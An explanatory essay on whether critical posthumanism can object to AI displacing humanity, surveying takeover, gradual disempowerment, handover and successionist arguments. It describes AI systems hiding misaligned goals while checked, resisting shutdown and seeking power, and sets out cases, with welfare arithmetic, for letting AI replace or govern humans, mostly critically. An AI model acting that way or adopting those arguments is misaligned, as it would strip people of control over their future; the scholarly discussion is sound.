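# Critical posthumanism and the case for preventing human disempowerment by AI

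## Decentering the human and the question it raises about AI

Critical posthumanism is a movement in the humanities that criticises humanism, especially the belief that human beings are a separate and superior kind of being. It took shape in literary and cultural theory in the 1990s and has since spread to fields including geography, theology and animal studies. Its adherents want to "decenter the human", which means to stop treating the human as the centre or measure of knowledge, value and agency. They want to move beyond humanism, but they are not calling for the end of humankind.

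AI makes that last distinction harder to maintain. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, a TIME opinion piece, Marshall (2026) wrote that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Some people in and around the AI industry would welcome this. Anyone who opposes it seems to need a reason why humans in particular should keep control of the future, and critical posthumanists have spent some thirty years arguing against the most familiar one. This raises the question of whether they still have any grounds to object.

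### Humanism, anthropocentrism and exceptionalism

In ordinary English a humanist is usually a secular person who trusts reason and cares about human welfare. In this debate *humanism* means something more specific, a set of claims about what humans are. Stefan Herbrechter, who wrote one of the first comprehensive introductions to the field, sets them out in *Critical Posthumanism*. Humanists, on this account, hold that all humans share a universal nature, that they are exceptional and radically different both from animals and from machines, and that they are free subjects who determine their own history from a position above the rest of nature. (Plenty of self-described humanists would not sign all of that. Herbrechter grants that the word also covers a secular and scientific tradition with a fair claim to be progressive.)

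Critical posthumanists object to these claims partly on political grounds. Humanists meant "man" to stand for everyone, but Herbrechter argues that in practice the term carried patriarchal, white and Eurocentric norms, and people who did not fit them were treated as less than fully human. That history helps explain why feminist scholars such as Donna Haraway, N. Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti did so much to found the movement. Critical posthumanists also object on factual grounds. Darwin placed humans among the primates, Freud denied that the conscious mind controls its own thoughts, and Herbrechter counts artificial intelligence among the more recent challenges to the idea that humans are autonomous agents. Critical posthumanists conclude that humans became what they are through "entanglement" with other living things and with their tools, and that no sharp boundary separates them from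 either.

Posthumanists often attack anthropocentrism and human exceptionalism together, but the two ideas need to be kept apart. *Anthropocentrism* means treating human interests or the human viewpoint as the measure of everything else. *Human exceptionalism* is the view that humans differ in kind from all other beings and have a higher worth or standing because of it. In *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, Herbrechter describes a worldview as anthropocentric if humanity occupies the central position in it, and humanism as crediting humans with an exceptional status and value, but does not dwell on the distinction.

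A person can be anthropocentric without being a human exceptionalist, and the reverse. A forestry official who values a wood only for its timber and walking paths is anthropocentric, but may also think that humans are just unusually clever apes. A religious believer may think that God gave souls only to humans, along with a duty to look after animals for the animals' own sake. That believer is an exceptionalist whose ethics extends well beyond human interests. The distinction matters here because the charge against posthumanism is about exceptionalism, and someone could give up the belief in a higher human worth and still care a great deal about what happens to people.

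### Two readings of "posthumanism"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "posthumanism", which Herbrechter reads in two ways in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (May 2026). Read as "posthuman-ism", it means talk about the posthuman, a being that comes after the human, which suggests that humans will be gone. Read as "post-humanism", it means thought that positions itself after humanism. This second reading doesn't imply that humans will disappear, since people can stop believing a set of doctrines and carry on as before.

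Herbrechter is a partisan of the critical movement, and this is partly a proposal about how people should use the word. In *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, Herbrechter concedes that it is unclear whether the prefix "post" signals the end of the human or of humanism. The distinction is still the right starting point, because authors differ in which of the two they mean and readers can check each text for it.

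It also separates critical posthumanism from *transhumanism*, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Transhumanists hope for much longer lives, greater intelligence and perhaps minds that run on computers, and many of them call the beings this would produce "posthuman". For Herbrechter, the popular idea that humans are turning into posthumans, or that AI is replacing them, belongs to transhumanism. Critical posthumanists use the word for different purposes. Herbrechter treats the posthuman as a figure, like a cyborg or a monster in a story, that shows how contested the idea of the human has always been. Braidotti treats it as more than a figure and applies the word to people whom humanists never counted as fully human.

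Transhumanism and critical posthumanism share a vocabulary but are opposed. *Critical Posthumanism* argues that transhumanists still believe that humans are exceptional, that they can perfect themselves, and that the mind can leave the body behind, all of which critical posthumanists reject. Herbrechter calls this "hyperhumanism". A transhumanist might well answer that one can want to cure ageing without holding any theory of the soul. But the disagreement is real, so one cannot attribute a transhumanist's hopes for the future to Haraway or Braidotti.

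Transhumanism in turn differs from *successionism*, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or should not be resisted. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the difference is that many Silicon Valley futurists want posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, whereas successionists would build separate, autonomous AI systems that displace us. Torres, a fierce critic of both camps, doubts that this difference would help ordinary humans much, because enhanced posthumans running the world would have little use for them either. But that is a prediction about transhumanism's consequences, and a transhumanist can sincerely want humans and posthumans to coexist.

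Journalists and popular writers often use "posthumanist" more loosely, for anyone who looks forward to humanity's successors or to its absence. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, an excerpt from a 2023 history of humanism, applies the word to people who anticipate a time when human life has drastically shrunk or vanished. The example is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, a half-serious campaign that the environmentalist Les U. Knight founded in 1991 to persuade people to stop having children. Bakewell calls posthumanism "a form of anti-humanism" and the opposite of transhumanism, but adds that both treat present humanity as something to leave behind. This is a fair description of Knight's campaign, but it is wrong about Herbrechter on the most important point, since Herbrechter explicitly denies wanting to overcome or negate the human.

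The labels have political consequences too. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called in its subheading for a "new humanism" to stop the successionists. Critical posthumanists oppose new humanisms almost as firmly as they oppose transhumanism because, in their view, every humanism so far has amounted to "humans first". A reader who learns of the dispute from the Vox article could easily assume they side with the successionists.

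### Takeover, gradual disempowerment and chosen handover

"AI displacing humanity" can refer to several different events, and extinction is only one possible outcome. *Human disempowerment* means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to shape its own future, with or without extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation could fail, uses a strict standard. People could remain numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered, but only if they had lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and had no realistic means of regaining it. Heavy reliance on machines or a temporary loss of control is not enough.

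Avoiding disempowerment also doesn't require humans to command every AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Because they are wary of mastery in general, some posthumanists may find that easier to accept than a demand for human rule over machines.

Three cases will recur. In a *takeover*, AI systems disempower humans by seizing control against their wishes. This is the case most familiar from films, although the systems need not be violent or hate anyone.

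*Gradual disempowerment* happens through many small steps, without anyone having to seize power, as institutions come to need human work and consent less. A firm or ministry hands one decision after another to automated systems because they are better at making them, and each step may be sensible on its own. The process is hard to stop because, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, the losses of control are subtle, and people may not detect them until they have already ceded their authority.

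In a *chosen handover*, humans voluntarily leave the future to AI systems. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the hopeful version that circulates in San Francisco, in which a godlike AI directs civilisation and people live on in comfort under its care. Teslo distinguishes this from wanting humanity to die out. Supporters of the handover mostly want people to survive, and think a benevolent AI would look after them better than they could look after themselves. For example, Teslo reads the blogger Scott Alexander as preferring to let such an AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people were satisfied that its goals were sound.

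It is uncertain how many people hold this view. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and reports that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had rejected it shortly before, but Williams was not persuaded. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the AI companies know people do not want a handover but have no better plan for what happens after they build superintelligent AI. He argues that every alternative is at least as bad as a handover, except not building it.

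Teslo argues that calling a handover "chosen" leaves unclear how most of humanity would consent to it. If a few companies made the choice, everyone else would experience something much closer to a takeover. A true handover would need the agreement of the people whose future it would decide, and perhaps of their descendants, who cannot give it.

Because of these differences, a posthumanist might have a good case against one form of disempowerment and none against another. Someone who condemns a takeover can point to people whose wishes the AI systems overrode. Gradual disempowerment may happen without anyone being to blame, and if a handover is truly voluntary, there may be no one who objects to it.

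### The charge against critical posthumanism

Bakewell's remark about anti-humanism comes near to a charge that a critic could put more exactly. What follows is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one opponent:

1. An objection to AI displacing humanity must rest on a worth or standing that only humans have.
2. Critical posthumanism denies that humans have any such worth or standing.
3. So critical posthumanism cannot object to AI displacing humanity.

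"Cannot" here means "cannot consistently". Posthumanists can dislike the prospect, but the argument is about whether they can give a reason for disliking it that fits their other beliefs. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a posthumanist who wants to object has to reject premise 1 or premise 2.

Premise 1 seems appealing when we imagine AI systems that are as capable as people and whose existence is at least as good for them as ours is for us. If they replaced us, the world would seem to contain at least as much value as before, and anyone who still objected would seem to be assuming that humans count for more just because they are human. Successionists rely on this kind of reasoning. Their opponents reply that there are other grounds for objecting. Replacement would harm the people alive now, however good their replacements were. People may also be entitled to *partiality*, which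 means giving extra weight to one's own people or kind without claiming that they are worth more in themselves. The dispute over premise 1 is about whether any of these objections works without tacitly assuming exceptionalism. It concerns everyone who opposes displacement, posthumanist or not.

Premise 2 is a claim about what a group of authors believe, so it has to be checked against their texts. Herbrechter certainly rejects the idea that humans are radically different in kind from animals and machines, but he also assigns humans a "special responsibility" towards other species. Critics may wonder whether this reintroduces a special standing for humans. Other theorists go much further and accept, or even welcome, an end of humanity. Premise 2 may well be true of only some posthumanists, in which case the charge would hold only against them.

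A version of the charge that assumes less may be harder to answer. Suppose premise 1 is false, and people can object to displacement without believing in a uniquely human worth. A human-rights lawyer or a utilitarian would then have grounds to object. A posthumanist might still have none, because posthumanism has no norms firm enough to support an objection. Many critical posthumanists favour a *flat ontology*, in which no kind of being is more fundamental than another, but this does not by itself establish what should be protected. In *Critical Posthumanism, Now* Herbrechter reports that posthumanists have not agreed on the future role of the human, and suggests that the ultimate question may be how "we" can survive "ourselves", "if indeed 'we' should". A critic could quote this in support of the charge, but the same text treats the survival of humans and other species as something people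 must work for. Whether posthumanist ethics can turn that concern into a definite judgement against an AI takeover is a separate dispute from the one about exceptionalism.

Another objection disputes neither premise. Critical posthumanists want to extend moral concern beyond humans, and some AI systems might one day have *moral status*, meaning that they would matter morally for their own sake and that others would owe them consideration. If so, keeping them from power could look like another case of a dominant group excluding others, which posthumanists have long objected to. The reply depends on whether owing a being consideration also means owing it a share in government, or full control of it.

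## The case for preventing human disempowerment by AI

People who want to prevent human disempowerment believe that AI systems could take control of the future from humans, and that this would be bad. The charge against critical posthumanism concerns only the second belief. Most of the literature is about the first, and writers tend to keep the moral case short because they expect readers to accept it already. How people might lose power also affects what there is to object to, so this section starts there.

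### The takeover argument

Developers train AI systems rather than programming their goals directly, and training can leave a system with goals that differ from the intended ones but produce the same good behaviour while anyone is checking. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but the worry is about systems that can plan far ahead and act in the world with little supervision.

Power is useful for almost any goal. A system that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to raise a company's share price would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. So a capable system with the wrong goal may have a reason to gather resources and resist correction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 analysis of power-seeking on this point, but adds that some capable systems may never seek power, depending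 on their goals and the constraints on them.

Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem in 2021. They considered a system whose goal is picked at random from a very broad range, and proved that for most goals the best plan favours situations that keep more options open. For example, suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to best fit its goal, staying on is the better choice three times in four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be the better choice 99 times in 100.

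But developers don't pick goals at random. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a formal study of how people could lose control to an AI system that advises them, reports that critics such as David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney object to the assumption that they do, and concedes the point. Training might mostly produce systems that accept shutdown. The theorem explains why power would be useful to many possible systems, but it doesn't show that the systems people actually build will seek it.

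The last part of the argument is that people may be unable to correct the mistake in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capabilities grow faster than control. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, and a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since control may have started well ahead of capabilities. The formula mostly helps to show that safeguards that are adequate today can become inadequate as AI capabilities grow, even if the safeguards themselves don't weaken.

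### How people could lose power without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever tries to seize it. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states more or less give people what they want. They call this "alignment", without claiming that existing societies are just.

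Societies stay aligned with human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Societies also depend on human labour and thought to function, which helps keep them aligned. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence at least as important as deliberate steering, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

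Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mainly because customers pay, and most customers can pay because they too have paid work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated ones. If AI systems can also do the complicated tasks, most people can no longer use their wages to influence what the economy produces.

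Competition could lead firms to disempower people even without any hostility towards workers, because a company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to a faster one that doesn't. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have, so human ability could decline before automation is complete.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

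Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat ideas and customs as subject to evolution, with some spreading because they help the people who adopt them and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, even the harmful ones have needed living people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a belief going without any human adherents. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models later adopted the same persona with little prompting. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so the example is only a hint of what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

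States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police to follow orders and has to worry that they might refuse. AI systems could do much of this work without developing a conscience or forming a rival faction. Governments would have strong reasons to use them, since a rival state may already be doing so.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Taxation is the easiest of these mechanisms to follow. A democracy that raises most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money when people are too ill, badly schooled or angry to work. Even selfish ministers therefore have a reason to pay for hospitals and schools and to accept being answerable to voters.

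Now suppose that AI systems take over most of the work. Wages shrink, and the profits of the companies that run the systems grow. The government taxes those profits instead of wages and may end up with more money than before. It uses some of the money to pay an income to people who have lost their jobs. At this stage everyone could be better off, and a politician who proposed the scheme would probably win an election on it.

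Redistribution deals with the economic problem by making people depend on the state for money, when the state used to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. Meanwhile, the state has less reason to serve its citizens, since a general strike would no longer stop anything important and teaching people to read brings in no extra revenue. If AI systems also do the policing, officials can break up a protest without wondering whether the officers will side with the protesters. Elections may continue for a long time, but a government that cuts the payments or ignores the result has much less to fear than it used to.

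"Rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their people, are a partial precedent. Political scientists have found that such governments can become less answerable to citizens, and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. This is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, though it had strong institutions before the oil and has kept taxing its workers. On the other hand, every oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and there is no historical case of a state that could do without them.

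### Why the loss might be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy part of society can't be relied on to rescue an unhealthy one, because influence between the economy, culture and the state can run in any direction, depending on which holds more power. Voters could make the state regulate companies, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both public policy and popular attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same on a larger scale. Remedies can also backfire. A state that polices AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains a great deal of control over what they hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the state avoids that danger, but leaves the state more exposed if AI-made media have already distorted their beliefs.

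This is the main reason Kulveit and colleagues call the result an *existential catastrophe*, which means roughly an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. People would lose the means by which they have corrected past mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues also think extinction could plausibly follow, since humans need a lot of land, food and energy and would have neither the money nor the political influence to secure them. The paper supports this last step less well than the others, because a society could neglect people badly without letting all of them die.

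They do think people can still intervene. Their proposals include measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, restricting AI ownership of assets, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that accepts them may fall behind one that doesn't. They also write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

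Much of this is a forecast based on economic reasoning and historical comparison. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests an intermediate stage that researchers could observe sooner. Before workers compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams work faster than unaided humans but produce work that reflects people's values less well, the economy could start to drift from those values while humans are still nominally doing the job.

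### Would obedient AI be enough?

The main criticism is that gradual disempowerment could not get very far if each AI system reliably did what its user intended. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers could achieve this at little extra cost. On this view, people who don't want to lose power can ask their AI systems what a proposed change will lead to, and refuse it if the answer is bad. A commenter on another LessWrong page, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argued that "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it, would solve this kind of problem.

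Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the objection. Each AI system can follow its instructions while people lose influence over society, because the instructions come from people and institutions under competitive pressure. Suppose the managers of one firm tell their obedient AI to make the firm as strong as possible, while the managers of a rival firm give the same order but insist on staying in charge. If human involvement slows a firm down, the first firm wins, and its managers have lost control even though their AI obeyed them. Another LessWrong commenter observed that an AI system that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. For example, people who prefer not to hear bad news can still come to harm with an obedient AI.

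The reply works only if keeping humans in charge is expensive, and nobody knows how expensive it will be. Owners could also hand over every decision and still keep the profits, as many shareholders do now.

A second criticism is harder to answer, because it accepts most of the paper and disputes only who ends up with the power. A commenter on the same page expected power to concentrate in a few humans, or in AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary way, instead of everyone gradually losing it. AI-run companies that make enormous profits would still have shareholders. The commenter asked how those shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician could win by pointing out that people are starving while the economy builds golden statues for AI gods.

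One of the paper's co-authors was sympathetic and agreed that the paper says too little about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. The co-author valued the idea partly because gradual disempowerment makes takeover more likely, but could still picture serious disempowerment in a world much like ours, and expected legal rights for AI systems to matter most. The critic kept asking for one concrete story in which every step is plausible and no human ends up in control. The request is fair, and the paper doesn't contain such a story. For most people, however, it might make little difference whether any human stays in control, because losing all influence to twelve billionaires would leave them about as powerless as losing it to machines.

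Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological objection that gradual scenarios include the feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives. Just as a rumour of insolvency can cause a run on a sound bank, the expectation of powerful AI alone could set off a major social conflict. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues portray citizens as rather passive, but they do discuss resistance and argue that competition will defeat it. The objection shows that the outcome is less certain than they make it sound, though the conflicts Jedlička expects could also go badly.

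### Why the loss would be bad

Opponents of disempowerment give several reasons why it would be bad if the forecast came true, and they often fail to distinguish them. The most obvious is *harm to living people*. A violent takeover would kill them, and absolute disempowerment could leave them hungry. This reason doesn't depend on believing that humans are superior, since starving is bad for an elephant too. It is a weaker objection to a future in which machines look after everybody well.

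Another reason is *lack of consent*, which counts against both a takeover and a handover arranged by a few companies. Gradual disempowerment is less straightforward, because people might agree to every step, by buying a service or accepting a payment, without agreeing to the outcome. The objection rests on the principle that beings who can give or refuse consent should be asked before others decide their fate. This principle would protect intelligent aliens just as well as humans.

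Some writers think that loss of self-government would be bad even if people were comfortable and had consented to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes three ways the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AI systems might disempower people. The systems might dominate people, make them less able to get what they want, or "disenfranchise" them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchised people could have pleasant lives and no cruel master, but they would have no real part in the decisions that matter most.

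*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) develops this reason by imagining an AI that acts in humanity's interests. It makes better decisions than people do, so it becomes irrational for them to decide anything, and their ability to think for themselves decays. Krook compares this to placing humanity under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian runs the life of someone judged unable to run it themselves. Krook argues that no reward could make up for the loss. American slave owners claimed that their slaves were happy, but we don't accept that as a defence of slavery.

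The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the slave owners were wrong about the facts. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, as writing that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. That refutes the slave owners, but it doesn't show what would be wrong with a servitude that really was happy. To show that, Krook needs another idea from the paper, that a free person is not subject to anyone else's arbitrary power, which even a kind master has. Any creature capable of running its own life could object to being under such power. Krook also says that autonomy is essential to being human and makes us freer than animals. That sounds more like exceptionalism, but the argument against arbitrary power doesn't depend on it.

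A fourth reason is the *loss of what humans value*. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that devotes almost all its activity to calculations no human understands, for purposes no human cares about. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a technologically brilliant civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Someone can want friendship, music or wild forests to survive without thinking that humans rank above other beings, so this reason may be anthropocentric but isn't exceptionalist. It is much weaker if the AI systems would care about the same things.

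The remaining reason is *special human dignity*. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching whose Latin title means "magnificent humanity", is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the Catholic Church's response to the treatment of workers in industrial economies. The shared date connects the new letter on AI to that earlier social teaching.

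In Catholic doctrine every human being has a dignity that comes from God, who created humans in his own image. People don't earn it by being clever or useful, so they can't lose it when a machine becomes cleverer or more useful. This gives a believer an objection that holds even if the AI systems are wise, kind and happy, which is more than most of the other reasons can offer. It is also human exceptionalism in the full sense. (Talk of "human dignity" doesn't always go this far. Lawyers often use the phrase to say that no person ranks below another, which leaves open how people compare with anything else.)

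Dignity is the only one of the five reasons that clearly depends on exceptionalism, though philosophers dispute whether some of the others also assume it. A critical posthumanist has to give up the Pope's appeal to dignity but can at least try to use the other four reasons. Kulveit and colleagues base their case against gradual disempowerment on what people want and their power to get it, and never claim that humans are worth more than other beings.

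## The successionist case for letting AI replace humanity

Kulveit and colleagues assume that the future should reflect what people want. Successionists ask why human wishes should still decide what happens once other minds live better lives than ours or understand more than we do. Few successionists want anyone killed, and one of the earliest expected people to enjoy a long and pleasant retirement.

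### From mind children to worthy successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its best-known image. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, foresaw a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The argument starts from the fact that humans inherit culture as well as genes. Until recently culture needed human brains to carry it, but machines now store much of it and do more each year to maintain it. Once machines can also repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec calls this a "genetic takeover" and writes that our DNA will then be "out of a job". (Here culture takes over from genes, which could happen without any machine seizing power.)

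*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) adds a timetable and a political plan. It predicts that robots will reach general human competence by about 2040 and do nearly all the work. The state would tax the automated companies and pay everyone a pension, by gradually "lowering the retirement age towards birth". Robots would get no vote, and Moravec sees little wrong with keeping them in bondage, since their builders can make them enjoy it. Anyone who wanted to become much more than human would have to give up legal humanity and leave Earth. These former humans and some stray companies would redesign themselves and compete in space until they were vastly more intelligent than anyone on Earth. Humans would live comfortably on Earth, while the major developments happened elsewhere. This arrangement depends on voters keeping control of the companies that support them, which Kulveit and colleagues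 doubt they could do.

Several later writers go further or speak more bluntly. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025, describes AI as the next stage of the universe. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, helped found *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology and markets to develop as fast as possible. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella runs events on the "worthy successor". According to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine "the future path of life itself".

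The most careful statement of this case is the philosopher Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017). Shiller argues that humans should arrange their own extinction once they can create artificial beings with much better lives.

Together, these writers make four arguments that support different conclusions. Some of the arguments would at most show that AI systems deserve a place in the future, not that humans should give up theirs.

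### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* takes the story from *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. In Tegmark's telling, Page also called Musk "speciesist" for worrying about what AI might do to humanity. *Speciesism* means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in the 1970s by comparing the mistreatment of animals to racism and sexism.

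Shiller applies the argument to AI by imagining artificial beings that can do everything we think matters in a human life, including falling in love, suffering, writing novels and wondering about the structure of reality. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build such beings, and says that it is then morally irrelevant that they are made of silicon. On this view, someone who still prefers humans is relying on the kind of attachment that also makes people favour their own race or sex. Verdon's movement reaches the same conclusion with less argument. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) call it "anthropocentric" to accept only transhumanism as a moral path, and expect people to come to see that attitude as we now see the belief that the sun circles the earth.

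But rejecting speciesism doesn't get anyone as far as replacement. Someone who thinks a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a person doesn't conclude that pigs should inherit the farm. If AI systems' interests count equally with ours, we may not destroy them for our convenience, and by the same principle they may not destroy us for theirs. (Some philosophers, notably Bernard Williams, also defend a degree of loyalty to one's own species.)

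A successionist can answer that equal consideration is harder to maintain when resources are scarce. The land and energy that support one human family might support several artificial families with happier lives. If their happiness counts as much as ours, reserving the land for humans looks like favouritism after all. But this reply compares people who exist with beings who don't exist yet, so it depends on a principle about what we owe to future generations.

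### Shiller's argument in numbers

Shiller begins with a principle that most people accept: we should not enrich ourselves slightly when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who those generations will be. The last clause addresses the *non-identity problem*, which philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A decision to keep burning coal changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so a century later different individuals exist than would have otherwise. Those who suffer from the warmer climate can't complain that the decision left them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. Most of us still think the decision was wrong.

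Shiller moves from this to the *Future Beneficence Principle*, which says that we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, again even if this changes who will exist. Shiller answers the objection that failing to help is less bad than doing harm by arguing that the two are hard to tell apart here. Our choice determines which of two groups will exist, one better off than the other, and doesn't raise or lower the welfare of any particular future person. A duty not to lower future welfare therefore amounts to a duty not to choose the worse-off group, which seems to be the same as a duty to choose the better-off one. Besides, almost every policy with long-term effects does some good and some harm, so hardly any would be permissible if only the harm counted.

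Successionists argue that human lives are far from ideal because evolution shaped our bodies and minds for survival instead of happiness. We age, we want things we can't have, and we are often cruel. Artificial beings could have better lives and might need fewer resources. On this view, the "good and decent thing" would be to stop replacing ourselves with new humans and create artificial beings instead.

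A hypothetical example shows how much depends on what one counts. Suppose a planet has 100 units of resources. A human life uses one unit and has a welfare of 6, while an artificial life uses a quarter of a unit and has a welfare of 9.

| In each generation | Humans only | AI only | One tenth of resources for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beings | 100 | 400 | 10 humans, 360 AIs |
| Welfare per life | 6 | 9 | 6 and 9 |
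| Total welfare | 600 | 3,600 | 3,300 |

If only total welfare counts, replacement gains 3,000 units in each generation, or 30,000 over ten. Against this we have to set the losses of the 100 people alive now. Suppose they all agree to have no children, and each regrets it enough to lose 1 unit. That costs 100, and replacement wins easily. It also wins if someone kills them all halfway through their lives. Each then loses 3 units, which comes to only 300. (Counting average welfare instead makes little difference to the result, since 9 is more than 6 however many beings there are.)

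Shiller doesn't accept the killing. Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people, and the principle applies only when the cost to ourselves is comparatively low. On this view, humanity would die out by having fewer children or none, and the last generation would have its artificial offspring for company. Shiller leaves open whether declining would be wrong. Shiller therefore gives the losses of existing people some weight that a simple total leaves out.

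One way to apply that weight is to multiply existing people's losses by some large number. At a multiplier of 200, the 300 units lost in the killing become 60,000, which is more than the 30,000 gained over ten generations. But over 100 generations the gain is 300,000, which exceeds the weighted loss. Any fixed multiplier fails if the future is long enough. A limit on what anyone may do to existing people does protect them, however large the gain. Under that limit, nobody may impose serious losses on them in order to create others who would be better off.

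Another reply is that beings who never exist don't miss anything. Forgoing the 30,000 units then harms nobody, and even the 100 units of regret are enough to decide against replacement. But by the same reasoning, our descendants would have no complaint about the coal, and Shiller remarks that few people are willing to accept that we owe future generations so little.

I don't see how the arithmetic could rule out a truly voluntary replacement in which existing people lose nothing. But the numbers make complete replacement look less urgent than it first seems. In the last column of the table, humans keep a tenth of the resources, and total welfare is about 8 per cent lower than under complete replacement. Shiller considers a similar compromise when discussing the value of diversity, and grants that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. If artificial beings can live comfortably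 in space, as Moravec expected, even the 8 per cent loss may be avoidable.

Shiller also admits that a reader who finds the conclusion absurd may take that as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. Shiller's two explicit assumptions are that we will be able to give artificial minds every morally relevant feature we like, including consciousness, and that we can do so without giving them our vices. The second would be a large achievement. The takeover argument in the previous section is mostly about how hard it is to give a machine the character we intend.

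### Would better minds have access to higher goods?

In the arguments so far, artificial beings have the same kinds of good things as humans, but more of them. Other successionists hope for kinds of value that humans can't appreciate, as a mouse can't appreciate a symphony. Moravec imagined intelligence spreading until it had converted crude physical nature into "fine-grained purposeful thought".

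A 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, makes a more sober case. It argues that we should expect AI systems to make much better decisions than we do on many important subjects, including moral ones, and that a world locked into something close to today's human values would probably miss almost all the value it could have had. It concludes that we should hand decisions to AI systems that are willing to revise their values through careful philosophy. The essay argues for a handover that humans choose, but a successionist can add that the wisest decision might be to bring about a world without us.

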